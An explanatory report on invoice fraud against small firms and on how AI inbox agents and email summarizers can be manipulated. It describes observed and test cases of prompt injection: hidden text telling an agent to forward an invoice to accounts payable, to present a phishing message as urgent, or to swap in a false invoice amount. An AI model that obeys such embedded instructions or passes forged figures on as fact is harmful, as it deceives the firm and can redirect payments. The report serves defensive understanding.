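# Small-Business AI Agents as Targets of Mass Email Fraud

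## Small firms, invoice fraud and AI agents that read email

Business email compromise (BEC) is fraud in which a criminal poses as a trusted person or supplier, or takes over their account, to obtain a payment. It works when someone in a firm believes a message and sends money. In the past few years, software vendors have begun selling small firms AI tools that read the same messages, and some newer tools can answer an email, enter a bill in the accounts or schedule a payment. A firm of eight people that uses such a tool usually has nobody whose job is security. Could criminals defraud many of these firms at once by targeting the software instead of the bookkeeper? And would the protections these firms already have, or can cheaply get, stop them?

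### One changed account number

An imaginary joinery firm buys timber from the same yard every month. A criminal gets hold of the password to the yard's mailbox and reads the correspondence for a while without changing anything, learning which customers owe the yard money, how much, and when they usually pay. Shortly before the next bill falls due, the joinery's bookkeeper receives an email saying that the yard has changed banks and giving a new account number. The email comes from the yard's real address, in an existing thread about a real order. The bookkeeper updates the supplier's record in the accounting software, and when the invoice arrives, the firm pays it into the new account. The firm learns that something is wrong three weeks later, when the yard rings to ask about the missing payment.

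The invoice in this story was genuine. The amount was right and the timber had arrived, so comparing the bill with the order would not have exposed the fraud. A single false email had earlier changed a record that the firm would have relied on for every later payment to that supplier.

In invoice fraud, a criminal sends a false invoice, or a real one with changed bank details, to trick the victim into paying them. It is one form of business email compromise (BEC), which also includes messages in the boss's name asking for an urgent transfer. A criminal who cannot get into the supplier's mailbox can write from an address that looks like the supplier's, which is easier to arrange but also easier to spot.

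Cases in the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims, follow the same pattern with larger sums. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri received payment instructions for more than $1.3 million, apparently from the title company handling the sale. The account belonged to a criminal's go-between. When the FBI asked banks to freeze it, investigators found that other victims had also wired money there, and that the account's owner was a fraud victim too, who had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the sending bank recalled it.

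The Oregon recall matters for any large-scale fraud. Email addresses cost criminals almost nothing, but they also need bank accounts to receive the money, and these seem to be scarce enough that criminals use the same one for several victims. Reporting one fraud can therefore protect the next victim, if somebody notices the first loss in time.

### What the loss figures cover

The FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise (BEC) in 2025, with losses of $3,046,598,558, or about $123,000 per complaint. Some sources pair the 2025 losses with the 2024 count of 21,442 complaints, which gives an incorrect average of $142,000.

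| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | about $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | about $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | about $123,000 |

Complaints rose by about 16 percent in the last year, while the average loss fell for the second year in a row. This could mean that the crime is spreading to smaller victims or that a few very large cases dropped out of the total, but the published figures don't show which.

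BEC made up about 2.5 percent of all complaints to the center in 2025 and nearly 15 percent of all losses. Only investment fraud cost more. Phishing and spoofing, the category for unsolicited messages that seek passwords or personal details, drew almost eight times as many complaints as BEC but cost about $1,100 each. BEC is expensive because the victim willingly sends a business-sized payment, mostly by bank transfer. Wires and transfers over the American ACH network account for 86 percent of the payment types in BEC complaints.

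The $123,000 is a poor guide to what a small firm loses. It is a mean, so a single case like Oregon's counts as much as dozens of ordinary ones. The FBI does not break down BEC losses by size of firm, and some complainants are private individuals, such as house buyers. People aged 60 or over filed 4,566 complaints, some for themselves and some on behalf of a business. The law firm Alston & Bird, summarizing the report for clients, describes BEC as a persistent risk for organizations of all sizes, and the data support little more than that. CyberScoop, a security news site, points out that the whole count depends on what victims choose to submit, so it leaves out unreported crime.

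Victims recover some of the money. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team handled 3,900 cases across all types of fraud and got banks to freeze $679 million, or 58 percent, of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take. But even if all 3,900 cases had involved BEC, the team would have reached fewer than one in six of the year's BEC complainants.

Of the 24,768 BEC complaints, 135 mentioned AI, or about half a percent. Those complaints reported losses of $30.3 million, about 1 percent of all BEC losses. The 135 is better read as a minimum, because the center applies its AI label when a complaint refers to AI, which depends on what the victim noticed. A bookkeeper who receives a well-written email cannot tell whether AI wrote it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud likewise do not realize how far AI was involved.

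The label also mainly covers criminals' use of AI. The FBI's examples for BEC are chat programs that imitate an executive's emails and cloned voices used to request a transfer. The FBI has no label for fraud that deceives the victim's own software. If that happened to an American firm in 2025, the loss is probably included in the ordinary BEC total, and nobody could identify it there.

Figures by firm size have to come from Australia or Britain. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024-25 factsheet for businesses and organisations* (2025) gives the average cost that businesses estimated for each cybercrime they reported. In the British government's yearly *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, firms instead report whether they had any breach or attack in the past twelve months.

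| Size of firm | Australia: average cost per report, 2024–25 | Change on the year before | UK: share with a breach or attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Micro | no separate figure | – | 42% |
| Small | A$56,600 | up 14% | 46% |
| Medium | A$97,200 | up 55% | 65% |
| Large | A$202,700 | up 219% | 69% |

The A$56,600 figure (about US$37,000) is based on the firms' own estimates and covers all cybercrime, including BEC. It is well below the American BEC average but still a serious sum for a business with a handful of staff.

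The lower British figure for small firms may partly reflect fewer attacks. Phishing alone reached 38 percent of UK businesses, and firms with more mailboxes receive more of it. But firms can only report attacks that somebody notices, and the smallest firms have the fewest people looking, so part of the gap between 42 and 69 percent may come from unnoticed attacks. In Australia, *4 in 5 SMEs report being exposed to scams* (Santhebennur, 2026) gives a much higher figure for small and medium firms, though being exposed to a scam is a looser test than suffering an attack.

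In Australia, the average cost of a reported cybercrime to a medium-sized business rose another 45 percent in 2025–26, to A$141,300, according to The Queenslander's *‘Take action’: alert as cyber outages set to intensify* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's explanation is that larger businesses have senior IT managers and smaller ones cannot afford them. The number of reports fell from more than 84,700 the year before to a little over 82,000, according to the Directorate's *ASD releases seventh annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26*. The Directorate says in the same release that AI is making scams and phishing more efficient and more convincing, but any such effect does not yet show in the number of reports.

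### How an agent reads an email

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and can take actions, such as sending email or scheduling a payment. An inbox agent is an AI agent that reads a firm's incoming email and may summarize, answer, forward or act on it.

The model in an agent works in a loop with ordinary software, which handles all access to the mailbox and the bank. Suppose the joinery's owner asks an agent to enter this week's bills and schedule the ones that are due. The software gives the model the owner's request and a list of available operations: search the mail, open a message, add a bill, schedule a payment. The model outputs a line of text that specifies one of these, such as a search for invoices. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then outputs a command to open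 the first message, and the software adds the full text of that message to the input. The loop continues until the job is finished.

The agent is vulnerable because the model receives the vendor's standing instructions, the owner's request and the text of the email as one continuous input when it decides what to do about the timber bill. Developers put markers between these parts and train the model to give the owner's words more weight than a stranger's. This training helps a good deal, but it only makes the model likely to favor the owner's words, and it can fail on text unlike anything in the training. No separate mechanism guarantees that the model will treat the words of an email as information and not as instructions.

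Prompt injection exploits this. Here the term means text that an outsider places in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison named it in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as if it were a command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed data to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent safeguard, because instructions and data reach them as the same kind of input.

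Training the model to ignore every instruction it finds in an email would defeat the agent's purpose, because business email consists largely of instructions. A supplier asks for payment by Friday, or wants a different order number on the next bill, and the owner installed the agent to deal with such requests. The agent has to carry out the ones the owner would want carried out and leave the rest. To do that, it has to judge who is writing and what the owner would think, which is what the joinery's bookkeeper got wrong.

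A criminal can therefore defraud a firm through its agent in two ways, which call for different protection. The first is simple deceit. An agent that reads the email about the yard's new bank account and updates the supplier's record makes the same mistake a person could make, only faster. The email contains nothing aimed at software, so a filter that looks for prompt injection would find nothing in it to block. The second is prompt injection, where the outsider's text redirects the agent to do something that nobody in the firm asked for. This can cause harm even if the agent makes no payment. In the joinery case, the criminal had to break into a mailbox to learn who owed what to whom. An outsider who could induce an agent to forward old invoices would get the same information without the break-in.

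### What small firms run, and what it may do

The tools on sale differ most in what they can do without a person. The permissions listed below are those each product had at launch. Vendors often change them, so the settings in a firm's own account matter more than which product it uses.

The least dangerous of these agents are the assistants built into email suites. Microsoft opened its Copilot assistant to small firms in January 2024. In Outlook, it could summarize a conversation and draft a reply, but a person had to press send. Such an assistant cannot pay anyone, but it can still mislead. If its summary repeats a false account number, the reader may trust it and never open the original email, which shows the odd sender address.

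Accounting and payment software handles money more directly. In July 2025, Intuit added agents to QuickBooks, its bookkeeping product for small firms. One of them prepares invoices and writes reminders to customers who are late paying. Outgoing payments are riskier. Bill-payment software can read an incoming bill, fill in the supplier, amount and due date, and queue the payment. Such products commonly have an approval step, where an agent must wait for a person to confirm an action, but some let the firm waive it for small amounts or for familiar suppliers such as the timber yard.

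An owner can use a general personal agent for bookkeeping, although it isn't made for that. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could read a connected mailbox, operate a web browser and fill in forms on sites where the user had logged in, so it could send an email or place an order. OpenAI trained it to ask before making a purchase and required the user to watch while it did certain sensitive tasks, such as sending email. These safeguards offered real protection, but they depended on the user paying attention at the time.

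People can also host agents themselves. OpenClaw, a free program that the developer Peter Steinberger first published under another name in November 2025, runs on the owner's computer. It can read and send mail and run commands on the machine, with whatever access the owner has given it. There is no vendor to require an approval step. If the owner has stayed logged in to the firm's banking site on that computer, the agent may be able to reach the account.

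It is much harder to say how many small firms use AI agents that read email than how many use AI at all. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that in 2024 about 11 percent of firms with 10 to 49 employees used some form of AI, against 21 percent of medium-sized firms and 41 percent of large ones. Those figures are old and surely too low now, and they leave out firms with fewer than ten people, where much of the concern lies. More recently, Australia's Council of Small Business Organisations told a parliamentary inquiry that 32 percent of small businesses admit to sharing sensitive business or customer information with generative AI tools, according to The Queenslander's *Businesses cry out for help to fight off AI cyber risk* (2026). The share using such tools must be at least that high.

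Neither number measures the use of agents. An owner who pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot and asks for a polite answer counts toward both, but no criminal can reach that chatbot by emailing the firm. The relevant firms have connected a model to their mailbox and given it some power to act. They are probably still a small share of the firms that use AI, and any percentage would be a guess. The Australian figure does show that about a third of small firms have already given sensitive material to an AI tool, and connecting the mailbox is a more convenient way of doing the same.

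### When nobody has the security job

In a large company, the events at the joinery would involve several people. An administrator would decide which programs may connect to company mail, someone on the security team would see a warning about a strange login, and one clerk would enter a supplier's new bank details while another released the payment. A small firm has the same tasks but not enough people to divide them this way.

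Whoever installs the tool, often the owner, approves its permissions on a consent screen. Google's broadest Gmail permission covers reading, writing, sending and permanently deleting mail in a single grant, and an owner who wants the tool to work will click yes. The agent then has the same access as the account that approved it. In the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 73 percent of British firms restricted administrator rights, but in a firm of three the person with those rights is likely to be the person who reads the invoices.

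Alerts go to the administrator's address, which is again the owner's. A notice of a new login arrives among delivery updates and newsletters. If an agent manages the inbox, the owner may see the notice only as a line in a summary, or not at all if the agent has filed it away. An outside IT contractor may look after the laptops and passwords, but many firms have probably never discussed whether the contract also covers what an agent is allowed to do in the accounting software. The Australian council asked the inquiry for plain-language guidance on adopting AI safely, and called it urgent.

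The shortage of people does the most harm in payments. If the agent prepares the bills and the owner approves them, a fraudulent bill can reach the owner with the timber yard's name and the correct amount but the wrong account number, and hardly anyone knows a supplier's account number by heart. The owner's approval protects the firm only if somebody compares the number with a source outside the email, most simply by ringing the yard on a phone number the firm already had. A bookkeeper might have thought to do this, but an agent that updates the supplier records needs instructions to stop and ask before it changes an account number.

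## Two bulk email frauds against businesses in 2026

The criminal who defrauded the joinery had to read a supplier's mail for some time to rob one customer. Most fraudulent email to businesses doesn't take that much effort. In September 2026 Microsoft, which sells email filtering to companies, described two campaigns in which software seems to have done nearly everything until a person clicked, replied or paid.

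### Business loans by the million

One of Microsoft's detection rules matched about 21,000 emails on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) traced the jump to emails offering business loans and credit lines. The daily count peaked at 2.37 million on February 26 and dropped to almost nothing every weekend, which suggests a scheduled bulk mailing. By late March the weekday volume had fallen by about 80 percent, and after May 15 little was left.

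About 150 sender domains, all with names that suggested finance, accounted for most of the first day's mail. The names of the twenty busiest were combinations of just 28 words, such as "capital" and "boost", so the sender could easily make up new ones. The busiest domain sent 30,442 messages that day, around 2 percent of the total, so blocking it would have made little difference.

Microsoft had written the rule to find prompt injection. An outsider can hide instructions in characters that a language model reads but that don't appear on screen. The first version of the rule also caught the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which contain the same characters. After the researchers excluded those emojis, the remaining matches were mostly harmless until February 9.

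The researchers sampled the new messages and found no instructions for an AI. The sender had put an invisible character inside words like "funding", so that a filter searching for the word might miss it. The loan offers made up about 96 percent of what the rule flagged over the whole period, but someone who saw only the chart could have mistaken February 9 for the start of a mass attack on inbox agents.

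The trick achieved little against Microsoft's own filters. Microsoft says that layers that did not depend on the invisible characters, such as checks on sender and link reputation, flagged over 99 percent of the messages. The remainder could still have been as many as 23,000 emails on the busiest day, and the company doesn't say how many of those reached an inbox. It also notes that protection varies with a customer's license and settings.

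Microsoft also does not say what happened to people who clicked. It links the emails to an older campaign that the security company Fortra described in September 2025. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) reports Fortra's finding that thousands of AI-generated emails went to people applying for loans from the US Small Business Administration. The sites behind the emails collected detailed business and financial information, probably for more targeted fraud later. Those applicants are small firms almost by definition. Not every such email leads to theft. IRONSCALES, another email security company, followed the button in a similar message posing as the same agency and reached a private lender looking for customers.

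### Sending through a legitimate service

The loan emails went out through ActiveCampaign, a marketing service that many honest businesses use for newsletters. Filters judge mail partly by the record of the server that sends it, and ActiveCampaign's servers had a good one. About 92 percent of the volume in two measured weeks came from a single block of internet addresses, but rejecting everything from that block would also have blocked legitimate newsletters. The links in the emails pointed to ActiveCampaign's click-tracking sites, which honest customers also use.

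Email authentication doesn't solve this problem. The standard checks show whether a domain's owner has authorized a server to send its mail. A criminal who registers a new domain owns it and can authorize a marketing service to send its mail, just as a shop would. The checks can expose someone who forges the timber yard's address, but they don't show whether a newly registered lender is real.

ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its own moderation gives the same result with or without the invisible characters, and treats heavy use of them as suspicious. That addresses the invisible characters but does not explain how the accounts kept sending over a million messages a day.

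Other criminals used Amazon's bulk email service for a BEC campaign on June 1, 2026, according to Microsoft's review of email threats from April to June. The campaign reached more than 67,000 users at more than 42,000 organizations in under three hours, an average of fewer than two users per organization. A script sent the emails to shared addresses, such as those for payroll or accounts receivable, so the sender didn't have to find out who worked there. In some emails, the sender posed as a sales executive and asked for the list of customers with unpaid bills. In others, the sender posed as the boss and asked for the boss's salary to be paid into a new account. The sender only wanted a reply, so the emails had no links or attachments for a filter to inspect. A tiny tracking image showed which recipients had opened them.

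Microsoft's account of the June campaign describes no use of a language model. The script was ordinary Python that filled in names and addresses. Fortra reports a similar scale, saying that one BEC group sends millions of targeted messages a month, according to Channel Insider's *Fortra Warns Scripted Sparrow is Scaling Global BEC Attacks* (2025). However, Fortra, like Microsoft, sells email security.

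### A forged approval for nearly $50,000

On July 31, 2026, someone registered a domain that looked like that of ServiceNow, a company that sells workflow software to businesses. More than a million emails followed between August 3 and 5, sent through several accounts at outside email services. Microsoft's *Protecting organizations from AI-assisted executive impersonation and invoice fraud* (2026) reports that each email appeared to come from a senior executive at the recipient's company and told accounts payable staff that the invoice below was approved. The invoice requested nearly $50,000 by bank transfer for a one-year ServiceNow subscription. Underneath was a forged conversation between the executive and ServiceNow's president about the purchase.

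The joinery's criminal had to break into a mailbox to write inside a real conversation. Here the sender invented the conversation and sent it along with the bill. Most of it was a form with a few blanks:

| Part of the email | Largely the same in every copy | Changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender and signature | Position and layout | Executive's name and email address |
| Invoice | ServiceNow branding, purchase and invoice number | Company and executive billed |
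| Payment details | Bank transfer | Receiving bank, in at least some copies |
| Forged conversation | Story and order of messages | Names of the company and its executive |

The sender could have taken these personal details from a company website or a purchased contact list. As Microsoft describes the fraud, the sender did not need to know whether a company used ServiceNow or what it normally paid. The emails also contained mistakes. Some subject lines misspelled "payment", and the supposedly forwarded messages lacked the header lines that a mail program adds. In the forged conversation, the executive asked for the invoice to be sent straight to the staff, yet the email showed the executive forwarding it.

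The evidence that AI wrote any of this is weak. It comes mainly from the emails' underlying code, which had long explanatory comments, labeled sections, a very uniform structure, em dashes and rows of equals signs. Language models tend to write code like that, but so do tidy programmers, and any mail merge produces uniform copies. Microsoft itself says these signs cannot establish how much of the content AI generated. Smalley (2026), in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails*, repeats the caveat but opens with criminals' increasing use of AI, which is the part most readers will remember. Even if a model wrote the template, it may have done so only once, and ordinary software could then have filled in the names a million times, as it did in June.

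Invoice requests had almost disappeared from Microsoft's figures before this. In June they made up less than 0.4 percent of about 3.9 million BEC emails, or fewer than 16,000. If the company counts both the same way, the August sender sent more than sixty times that number in three days. The total for all BEC emails is nearly as unstable, so a low count in one month does little to predict the next. It reached almost 9 million in April because of a few large campaigns, then fell by 62 percent in May.

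Microsoft describes the August targets as enterprise users and doesn't break them down by size. This invoice would look odd to an eight-person joinery, which has no accounts payable department and probably no ServiceNow subscription. The June campaign is better evidence that one sender can reach tens of thousands of organizations in an afternoon, although Microsoft doesn't give their sizes either.

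Neither September report includes figures for losses. The published data are consistent with the August campaign earning nothing, or with one email in 100,000 leading to a payment, which would have brought the sender about half a million dollars. The data come from a company that recommends its own products in the same posts and has a commercial reason to stress the size of the threat and the quality of its filters.

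### What personal details do to people

A model could look up each recipient and write each one a different email, rather than only filling in a name. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 7,741 staff at a German university, as part of its regular security training. The software searched the web for each email address, had a model condense the results into a short profile, and had another write a message from a suitable invented sender. Each email took about 45 seconds and cost about three cents. A researcher who wrote 100 personalized emails by hand spent seven minutes on each.

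| Kind of email | Delivered | Clicked the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-written, personalized | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Human-written, personalized | 99 | 24.2% |
| AI-written, generic | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Human-written, generic | 1,918 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the gain from AI personalization when they conclude that it almost triples the click rate. Most of the people who got a generic email had no public information online, and they clicked less than people who did. Among staff with public information, 5.6 to 7.6 percent clicked on generic emails written by AI, and 3.3 to 6.1 percent on those written by a human. Personalization multiplied these rates by roughly one and a half to two, though the comparison groups had only about 100 people each. For the staff with the most information online, personalized emails did hardly better than generic ones, apparently because the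 model wrote vaguer messages when given a rich profile.

Other features of the trial probably lowered the rates. The staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, and the models were small ones that ran on the researchers' own hardware. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the work, argues from this that the real effect is larger. But the university also exempted the emails from its spam filter, and a click does not mean that the recipient would have made a payment. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Weinz and others, in which generic AI-written emails had click rates above 30 percent, particularly in smaller companies.

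The filter result may matter more than the clicks. The university's commercial filter flagged one of the 3,949 emails the researchers ran through it. Microsoft's filters flagged nearly all of the loan offers, which repeated the same domains and themes millions of times. Personalization removes much of the repetition from the text, but not from the way the mail is sent. The researchers point out that their small set of sender names would have exposed the campaign once somebody noticed it.

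A smaller trial found much higher rates. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), 54 percent of recipients clicked on fully automated personalized emails, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12 percent for a control message. The trial had only 101 people in four groups, or about 25 per group. The German trial is a better guide to the size of the effect, but its human baseline was one researcher working quickly, so neither trial establishes whether AI now matches a skilled human.

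To study why the details work, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers simulated phishing emails that a model had written with increasing amounts of information about their jobs. The share of responses choosing to open the link rose from 31.9 percent for emails based only on the person's workplace to 43.0 percent for emails that also used their role, a coworker and a shared project. Wrong details had the opposite effect, as when an email mentioned lesson plans to someone who doesn't write any. Participants knew that every message was fake, so the percentages don't predict behavior in a real inbox. Among those who would not have clicked, fewer chose to report the more personal emails and more chose to delete them, which in a real firm would leave the next recipient without a warning.

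Criminals may already be doing this to small firms. CyberScoop reports that hundreds of the security company Huntress's customers, including building trades, law firms and nonprofits, fell for phishing emails that Huntress believes AI had made unique. The attackers took over email accounts, and Huntress says it stopped any further damage. However, the criminal who targeted the joinery also started with a stolen account.

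### When an agent reads the same mail

The loan offers contained no instructions for an AI, and Microsoft reports none in the August invoices, so both campaigns relied on simple deceit rather than prompt injection. The rule for prompt injection caught the loan offers only by accident. Click rates for people cannot be applied to agents.

The August email contained everything an agent would need to enter a bill: a supplier, an amount, a due date, bank details and an apparent approval. An agent might be better than a tired bookkeeper at comparing the sender's name with the actual address, or at noticing that the firm has never paid ServiceNow before, if the software gives it that information. But it might be more likely to miss the odd layout, which can disappear when software converts an email to plain text. If its search covers the junk folder, it may also read messages that the filter had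 already set aside.

Models can recognize fraud when asked to. In a separate detection test in the 101-person study, an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 381 emails with about 97 percent accuracy and no false alarms. But the test doesn't show whether an agent told to enter this week's bills would stop to question whether a bill was genuine.

Emails that impersonate the boss are a particular problem for small firms, because the boss is often the person the agent takes orders from. The safest arrangement is for the agent to accept payment orders only through its own app and to treat any email from "the owner" as it would a stranger's.

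The June campaign illustrates a further weakness of agents that answer mail. According to Microsoft, around 90 percent of first BEC emails in the second quarter of 2026 did not ask for money and contained only an opening, such as asking whether the recipient was available. An agent could reply within seconds, at any hour, and confirm to the sender that the address was worth pursuing. Shared addresses for payroll or unpaid bills also suit agents, because the work is repetitive. If an agent sent a criminal the list of customers with unpaid bills, the criminal would know whom to defraud next.

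Success rates could also vary much more from one email to the next than they do with people. In the German trial, about one person in ten clicked, and the others had their own reasons not to. Thousands of firms may use the same agent with the same default settings, so an email could work on nearly all of them or almost none. Neither Microsoft's campaigns nor the trials on people show how often that would happen.

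## Invoice emails with instructions meant for an AI agent

On October 22, 2026, the email-filtering company Sublime Security observed a set of fraudulent invoices that, unlike the campaigns Microsoft described, contained instructions for an AI agent. The company's promotional page, *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, lists its post on the case, *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, under October 26. Trent (2026) describes the emails in detail in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*.

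### What the financial controller saw

The recipients were typically financial controllers, the people who oversee a company's accounts. Each received an invoice for about $88,000, apparently from a North American cybersecurity company. The covering message seemed to come from a co-founder or the chief executive of the recipient's own company and included earlier replies the sender had made up. The sender also claimed that a 10 percent discount was about to expire.

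Apart from the discount, this closely resembles the ServiceNow campaign in August. The discount gave the controller a reason to pay before checking, and it was less suspicious than a demand for secrecy because real suppliers often offer discounts for quick payment.

The fraud could work without any AI. A controller who had never used an agent would still have received a convincing request for a large transfer, and the sender lost nothing by also including instructions for an agent.

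A company with a financial controller is usually bigger than the joinery. Trent does not give the targets' sizes or the number of emails, so the case is evidence that a criminal tried this on companies with finance staff, but not that anyone has tried it on firms of eight people.

### What an agent could read

The email also contained an instruction, not visible on the controller's screen, for an agent to forward the message and the attached invoice to an address at the company's domain that looked like an accounts payable mailbox. The sender seems to have researched each target, because the address included a variation on the controller's username.

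An agent that helps with a controller's mail may well have permission to follow this instruction, because controllers routinely forward invoices to accounts payable. The instruction did not ask the agent to pay anyone, change a supplier's record or send anything outside the company, so a rule against sending company data to strangers would not have prevented the forwarding.

An agent that obeyed would have forwarded the invoice to accounts payable from the controller's real account. A clerk who would question a stranger's bill might accept one from the person who oversees the accounts. Many mail systems put a warning on messages from outside the company, but the forwarded copy would have come from inside. The forwarding would also have been genuine, whereas the August sender faked it.

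Still, forwarding an invoice doesn't mean it will be paid. Trent does not report whether the address worked at any of the targets. If the address didn't work, the controller would have received a delivery failure notice for a message they had never sent, which might have exposed the fraud. If it did, a clerk or a program would still have had to accept a bill from an unfamiliar supplier, and somebody would have had to release $88,000.

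In the joinery, one bookkeeper handles all the bills, and an invoice forwarded from the owner's mailbox would look like an instruction to pay it. Many accounting packages also give each customer an email address for forwarded bills and create a draft bill from whatever arrives there. A fake bill sent there would appear in the same list as the timber yard's bills, with the amount and bank details already filled in.

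### How the models responded

Sublime tried the email on several AI models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some flagged the attempt and recommended reporting the message. Trent does not describe any model forwarding the email. He also doesn't name the models or give counts, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate.

The results are less reassuring than they look, because a model that never mentions the hidden text may have ignored it, or other software may have removed it before the model received the email. In either case, the owner gets no warning. Repeating the instruction in a summary is a more useful failure, because the owner would see an odd line about forwarding an invoice. It is also unclear whether any of the models could have forwarded mail during the test, and a model that can only write a summary cannot obey an instruction to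 send something.

Trent reports no successful theft, and Sublime's page mentions none. Trent expects the method to spread, reasoning that criminals copy techniques that work, but nothing published shows that this one worked. Sublime also has a commercial interest in the subject. On October 21, the day before it observed the campaign, it published a news item about stopping prompt injection so that firms could safely use agents in their inboxes. That doesn't mean the emails weren't real. A company with a new detector will find things that earlier filters missed, so these may not have been the first emails of their kind.

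Headlines about hidden AI instructions can also refer to text meant to fool security filters. Sublime Security calls instructions "direct" if they are meant to make an agent act and "indirect" if they are meant to make a security filter classify a bad email as harmless. Most researchers call both kinds indirect because both arrive in outside material. In another post, Sublime Security describes a fake health insurance announcement with hidden text written to get it past AI-based security. The sender needed the email to arrive, but didn't need an inbox agent to obey the hidden text.

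### Barracuda's sample and its other examples

Barracuda, another email security company, published a report on October 7 about emails that address both the employee and the employee's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes the one sample that Barracuda describes in detail. The email looked like internal correspondence because the sender and recipient were the same mailbox. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass reputation filters. The message included the password for its attachment, and opening the attachment would have led to malware or the theft of login details.

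The hidden instruction was meant to make the assistant describe such a message as legitimate or urgent in its inbox summary, so that an employee who might have overlooked the message would go back and open it. The assistant did not need permission to send mail or pay bills to do this. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no victims.

Another of Barracuda's examples is much closer to the joinery's case. An invoice email contains a hidden instruction to add a false priority task to the summary, telling the reader to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who followed it would send the next payment to the criminal. Mascellino lists this among "real-world examples", along with a résumé with instructions for a screening tool to give the candidate full marks, and web documentation that could lead a coding assistant to add password-stealing code.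 Mascellino gives no date, target or number of emails for the invoice example, so it is safer to treat it as an illustration of what a criminal could try.

| Email | Evidence | What the sender wanted the AI to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $88,000 invoice | Sublime observed the campaign | Forward the invoice toward accounts payable |
| Apparent internal message with a locked attachment | Barracuda analyzed a sample | Present the message as legitimate or urgent |
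| Invoice with a change of payment details | Barracuda's example, without date or target | Add a false task to the summary |
| Health insurance announcement | Sublime's example of a real attack | Let the email past a security filter |

### A summary with a false amount

Researchers had already shown that an outsider can change an AI's summary of an email. 0din, a bug-bounty program for AI models, described an email in July 2025 that made Google's Gemini add a false warning and a fake support number to its summary, as IT Brew (2025) reported. The security company Forcepoint tested the same weakness with an invoice in August 2026.

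For that test, Gibney built a simple summarizer for Outlook (*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*). An add-in passed each email to a script, which joined the headers and the body into one text and sent it to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The model's standing instructions were to summarize the email and little else.

Gibney prepared two emails that looked almost identical on screen. One contained invisible text with a false invoice amount and date, along with instructions for the model to use these instead of the real details and not to mention the change. Gibney decided in advance what would count as success, then ran each email through the summarizer ten times.

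| What the summary contained | Clean email | Email with invisible text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False amount, €46,200 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| False date and time | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Name from the real email | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Real deadline | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The false amount was more than five times the real one. The missing facts may do a bookkeeper as much harm as the false ones, because a summary containing both versions would have raised a question. These summaries contained only the false version.

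The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Gibney set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero, so ten runs of the same email were close to one run repeated ten times. The test used a single message and a single model, and Gibney calls the setup "the most vulnerable way a system like this could be built." According to the software security company ReversingLabs, Gibney said the research proves the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions. His own post doesn't support that, since the test took place in an isolated lab with invented data and no safeguards.

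A large vendor's product would probably do better, but a summarizer that an owner built with a short script might not, because it could easily have the same design as Gibney's.

Invisible text also gives defenders something to look for. ReversingLabs quotes Steve Wilson, who leads a project that ranks the main security risks of software built on language models, as saying that malicious instructions are hard to recognize, but it is much easier to notice that an email contains a lot of text its recipient can't see. In Gibney's email, 472 of the 1,009 characters were hidden instructions, so a filter could have stopped it without working out what the text meant.

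### The same amount in plain sight

Forcepoint's second test, published on September 28, included an email with no invisible text. *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the design. Gibney's team made six emails. The false material was visible in some and hidden from the reader by one of two methods in the others. Each of these three arrangements had one version with an instruction to the AI and one without.

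The real message concerned a supplier review on August 24 and an unpaid invoice for €8,650. The researchers added what looked like a later message in the same conversation, which changed the date to September 3 and the amount to €46,200. *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), a Japanese account of the results, reports that the team summarized each email ten times and that all sixty summaries contained the false amount and date. Ten of those summaries were of an email that had no hidden text and nothing addressed to an AI.

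Removing hidden text would not have changed that email, and a search for commands would have found none. The model seems to have treated what looked like a later message as the current one, which is usually the right way to summarize a conversation. A filter that deleted earlier and later messages from the body of an email would ruin much ordinary business mail, because people quote each other in replies.

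Ahmed calls the result indirect prompt injection. The version with no instruction is better described as simple deceit, like the forged conversation under the ServiceNow invoice. A person who opened the email would also read €46,200 and might believe it. The summary is accurate in the narrow sense that the email contains that amount.

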